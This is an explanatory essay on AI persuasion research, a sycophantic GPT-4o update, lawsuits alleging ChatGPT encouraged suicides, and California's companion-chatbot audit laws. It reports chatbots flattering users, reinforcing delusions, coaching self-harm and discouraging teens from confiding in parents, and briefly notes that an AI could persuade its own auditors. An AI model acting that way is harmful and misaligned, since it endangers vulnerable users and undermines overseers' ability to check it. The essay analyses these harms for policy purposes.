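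Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained and instructed them mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version of about the same size. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear about AI, added less than half a point on average. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked much better, increasing its effect by 27 percent compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

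Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims made by the models and rated 81 percent as accurate, but about 30 percent of the claims from the most persuasive combinations of model and method were inaccurate. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because when the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with members of the general public, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. All of them could win cash bonuses. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them.

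| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI had an advantage in speed, writing almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay. When the researchers limited it to the length and pace of human messages, it only tied with the coached debaters. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

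The participants in these studies had agreed to a conversation, but many people would ignore a chatbot that brought up tax policy. The experiments therefore show how persuasive AI can be once it has someone's attention, and getting that attention may be the hard part in an election.

Like AISI's study of chatbots and voters, this work shows that a security-focused body still examines some societal harms. The first study was already under way when ministers narrowed the institute's work in February 2025, but the second used models released later. Persuasion fits a security remit fairly well, because a foreign government could use it in an influence campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that an AI system with bad aims could persuade the people who audit it.

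Emotional dependence fits that remit less well, and it would be hard to detect with experiments of this kind. Persuasion can shift the average opinion of thousands of participants, but dependence may seriously harm a few people without changing the average. If 0.15 percent of users become unusually attached to a chatbot, a trial with 2,000 typical users would include about three of them. The trial would also have to last weeks or months rather than nine minutes.

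### Why the EU code fits persuasion better

The EU code treats "harmful manipulation" as one of the four risks that every developer must assess. It defines this as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behavior by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized messages. A campaign that used a chatbot to mislead millions of voters would qualify. A developer that signs the code must assess this risk even if its own framework leaves out persuasion, as OpenAI's now does.

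The GPT-4o update doesn't fit the definition well. OpenAI had no strategy to distort anyone's beliefs, and the model agreed with whatever each user already thought, so there was no common message. Training a model to win approval from hundreds of millions of people arguably amounts to targeting a large population, but only if we stretch the word "targeting".

Dependence could still qualify through the code's open route, which lists public mental health among its examples. As with discrimination, a developer could exclude it by arguing that much weaker models pose the same risk. A regulator could reply that people grow more attached to a model that remembers them and converses well.

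### The lawsuits

In the United States, much of the early response came through the courts. One of the best-known cases concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. According to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in conversations with Raine, six times as often as Raine did. Such a count requires the complete record of a person's conversations, which outsiders can't get by testing the model.

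Dozens of private lawsuits against OpenAI had followed by October 2026, some of them concerning adults. In June, a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes another case, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his manic thinking. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three more cases in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

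In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies to ask for independent audits that would look for sycophantic and delusional answers. The letter could not compel these audits, but a judgment or settlement in a lawsuit might require them. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate cases.

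The eight states rely on consumer protection laws, which let them sue a company for deceiving its customers. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win people's trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users to harm themselves or others. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI replied that it has protections for young people, works with outside experts and wants industry-wide rules.

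The states would still have to prove these allegations. But consumer protection law has already led another company to make changes. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement bound only Meta, although the company urged competitors to take similar measures.

### California's companion-chatbot laws

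California legislators considered outside audits of companion chatbots before most of these cases began. According to California State Assembly staff, a July 2025 version of Senate Bill 243 would have required regular third-party audits and a published summary of the findings. The final law dropped the audits but requires companies to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. That year, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

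SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Raine, brought back the audits. Newsom signed it in September 2026. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), comes closer than the EU code to describing what went wrong with GPT-4o. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving children excessive praise, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging them from taking breaks. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use a chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day.

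From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarize the company's evaluations of several harms, including severe psychological harm and unlawful discrimination. If the company used only publicly available tests, it must explain why.

An outside audit must follow by January 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later, and then every two years. An April 2026 version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) would have required annual audits. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The company must publish a high-level summary, and the state attorney general can request the full report for cause.

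Auditors have to check the company's policies and internal controls, and document how it tested its safeguards. The law doesn't require them to test the chatbot themselves. An auditor could read that the company ran a test for flattery and confirm that someone acted on the result, without talking to the chatbot.

If the law had applied when OpenAI prepared the GPT-4o update, OpenAI might have decided that the change was too subtle to be a substantial modification, which the law defines as one that materially changes how the chatbot works or performs. If the update had counted as substantial, OpenAI would have had to assess the risks to children before release. But it would have needed an outside audit before release only if that assessment showed an increased risk. OpenAI's tests had generally looked good, so it could have released the update without an outside audit first.

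OpenAI supported the bill, including its aud requirement, which it listed among the key provisions (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*). But in April, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). Days before the bill passed, legislators narrowed the situations in which families can sue, according to Gizmodo. That change matters because a family's lawsuit can bring out records that an audit summary would omit.

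### Testing with simulated users

Outsiders don't need a company's permission to test its chatbot for sycophancy. The person who feigned an eating disorder ran a simple test, and researchers could make it systematic. They could write profiles of vulnerable users, such as a lonely teenager or someone developing a delusion, and have a second language model play each one over a long conversation. Clinicians would then grade the chatbot's replies without knowing which version of the model wrote them. Repeating the conversations after every update would show whether the model had become more likely to agree with a false belief or to discourage contact with friends.

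The test conversations need to be long, because even a model that is equally reliable throughout can look much safer in a short test. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, a test with one reply will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. Over 100 replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, if failures are independent. In 2025 OpenAI listed long conversations among the areas where it wanted to strengthen ChatGPT's safeguards. It has since built its own set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models at the time stayed more than 95 percent reliable in them.

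Tests like AILuminate, which grade answers to prompts, don't meet this standard. Simulated users can reveal that a model encourages dependence, but a language model playing a lonely teenager doesn't become dependent or stop seeing friends. Researchers would have to follow real users to study those effects, and they would need ethical safeguards for anyone who became ill.

### Wider tests or better laws

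People who favor dividing the work can point out that other regimes did respond. States used existing consumer protection laws against a new product, and California passed a law less than 17 months after the GPT-4o update. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Testing for flattery also doesn't require expertise in virology or a secure laboratory.

But the response has been slow for a product that changes several times a year. Most of California's new duties begin more than two years after the update, and the first audits are due more than three and a half years after it. The law's main protections cover children, so an adult with bipolar disorder still depends largely on the company's own tests and the courts. A court can compensate a family, but it usually hears the case long after the harm, when the company may already have replaced the model.

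The episode is therefore a good reason to test each major model, and each update that changes its personality, for sycophancy and emotional reliance, but a much weaker reason to move security specialists to this work. Psychologists and clinicians could test the public version without early access and publish the results within days. Invited testers would be more useful before release, if the company showed them routine updates and let them publish their findings.

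Measuring the effect on users would still require OpenAI's records. A sensible agreement would let an independent group compare signs of distress before and after an update, under strict privacy rules, and publicly report any increase.
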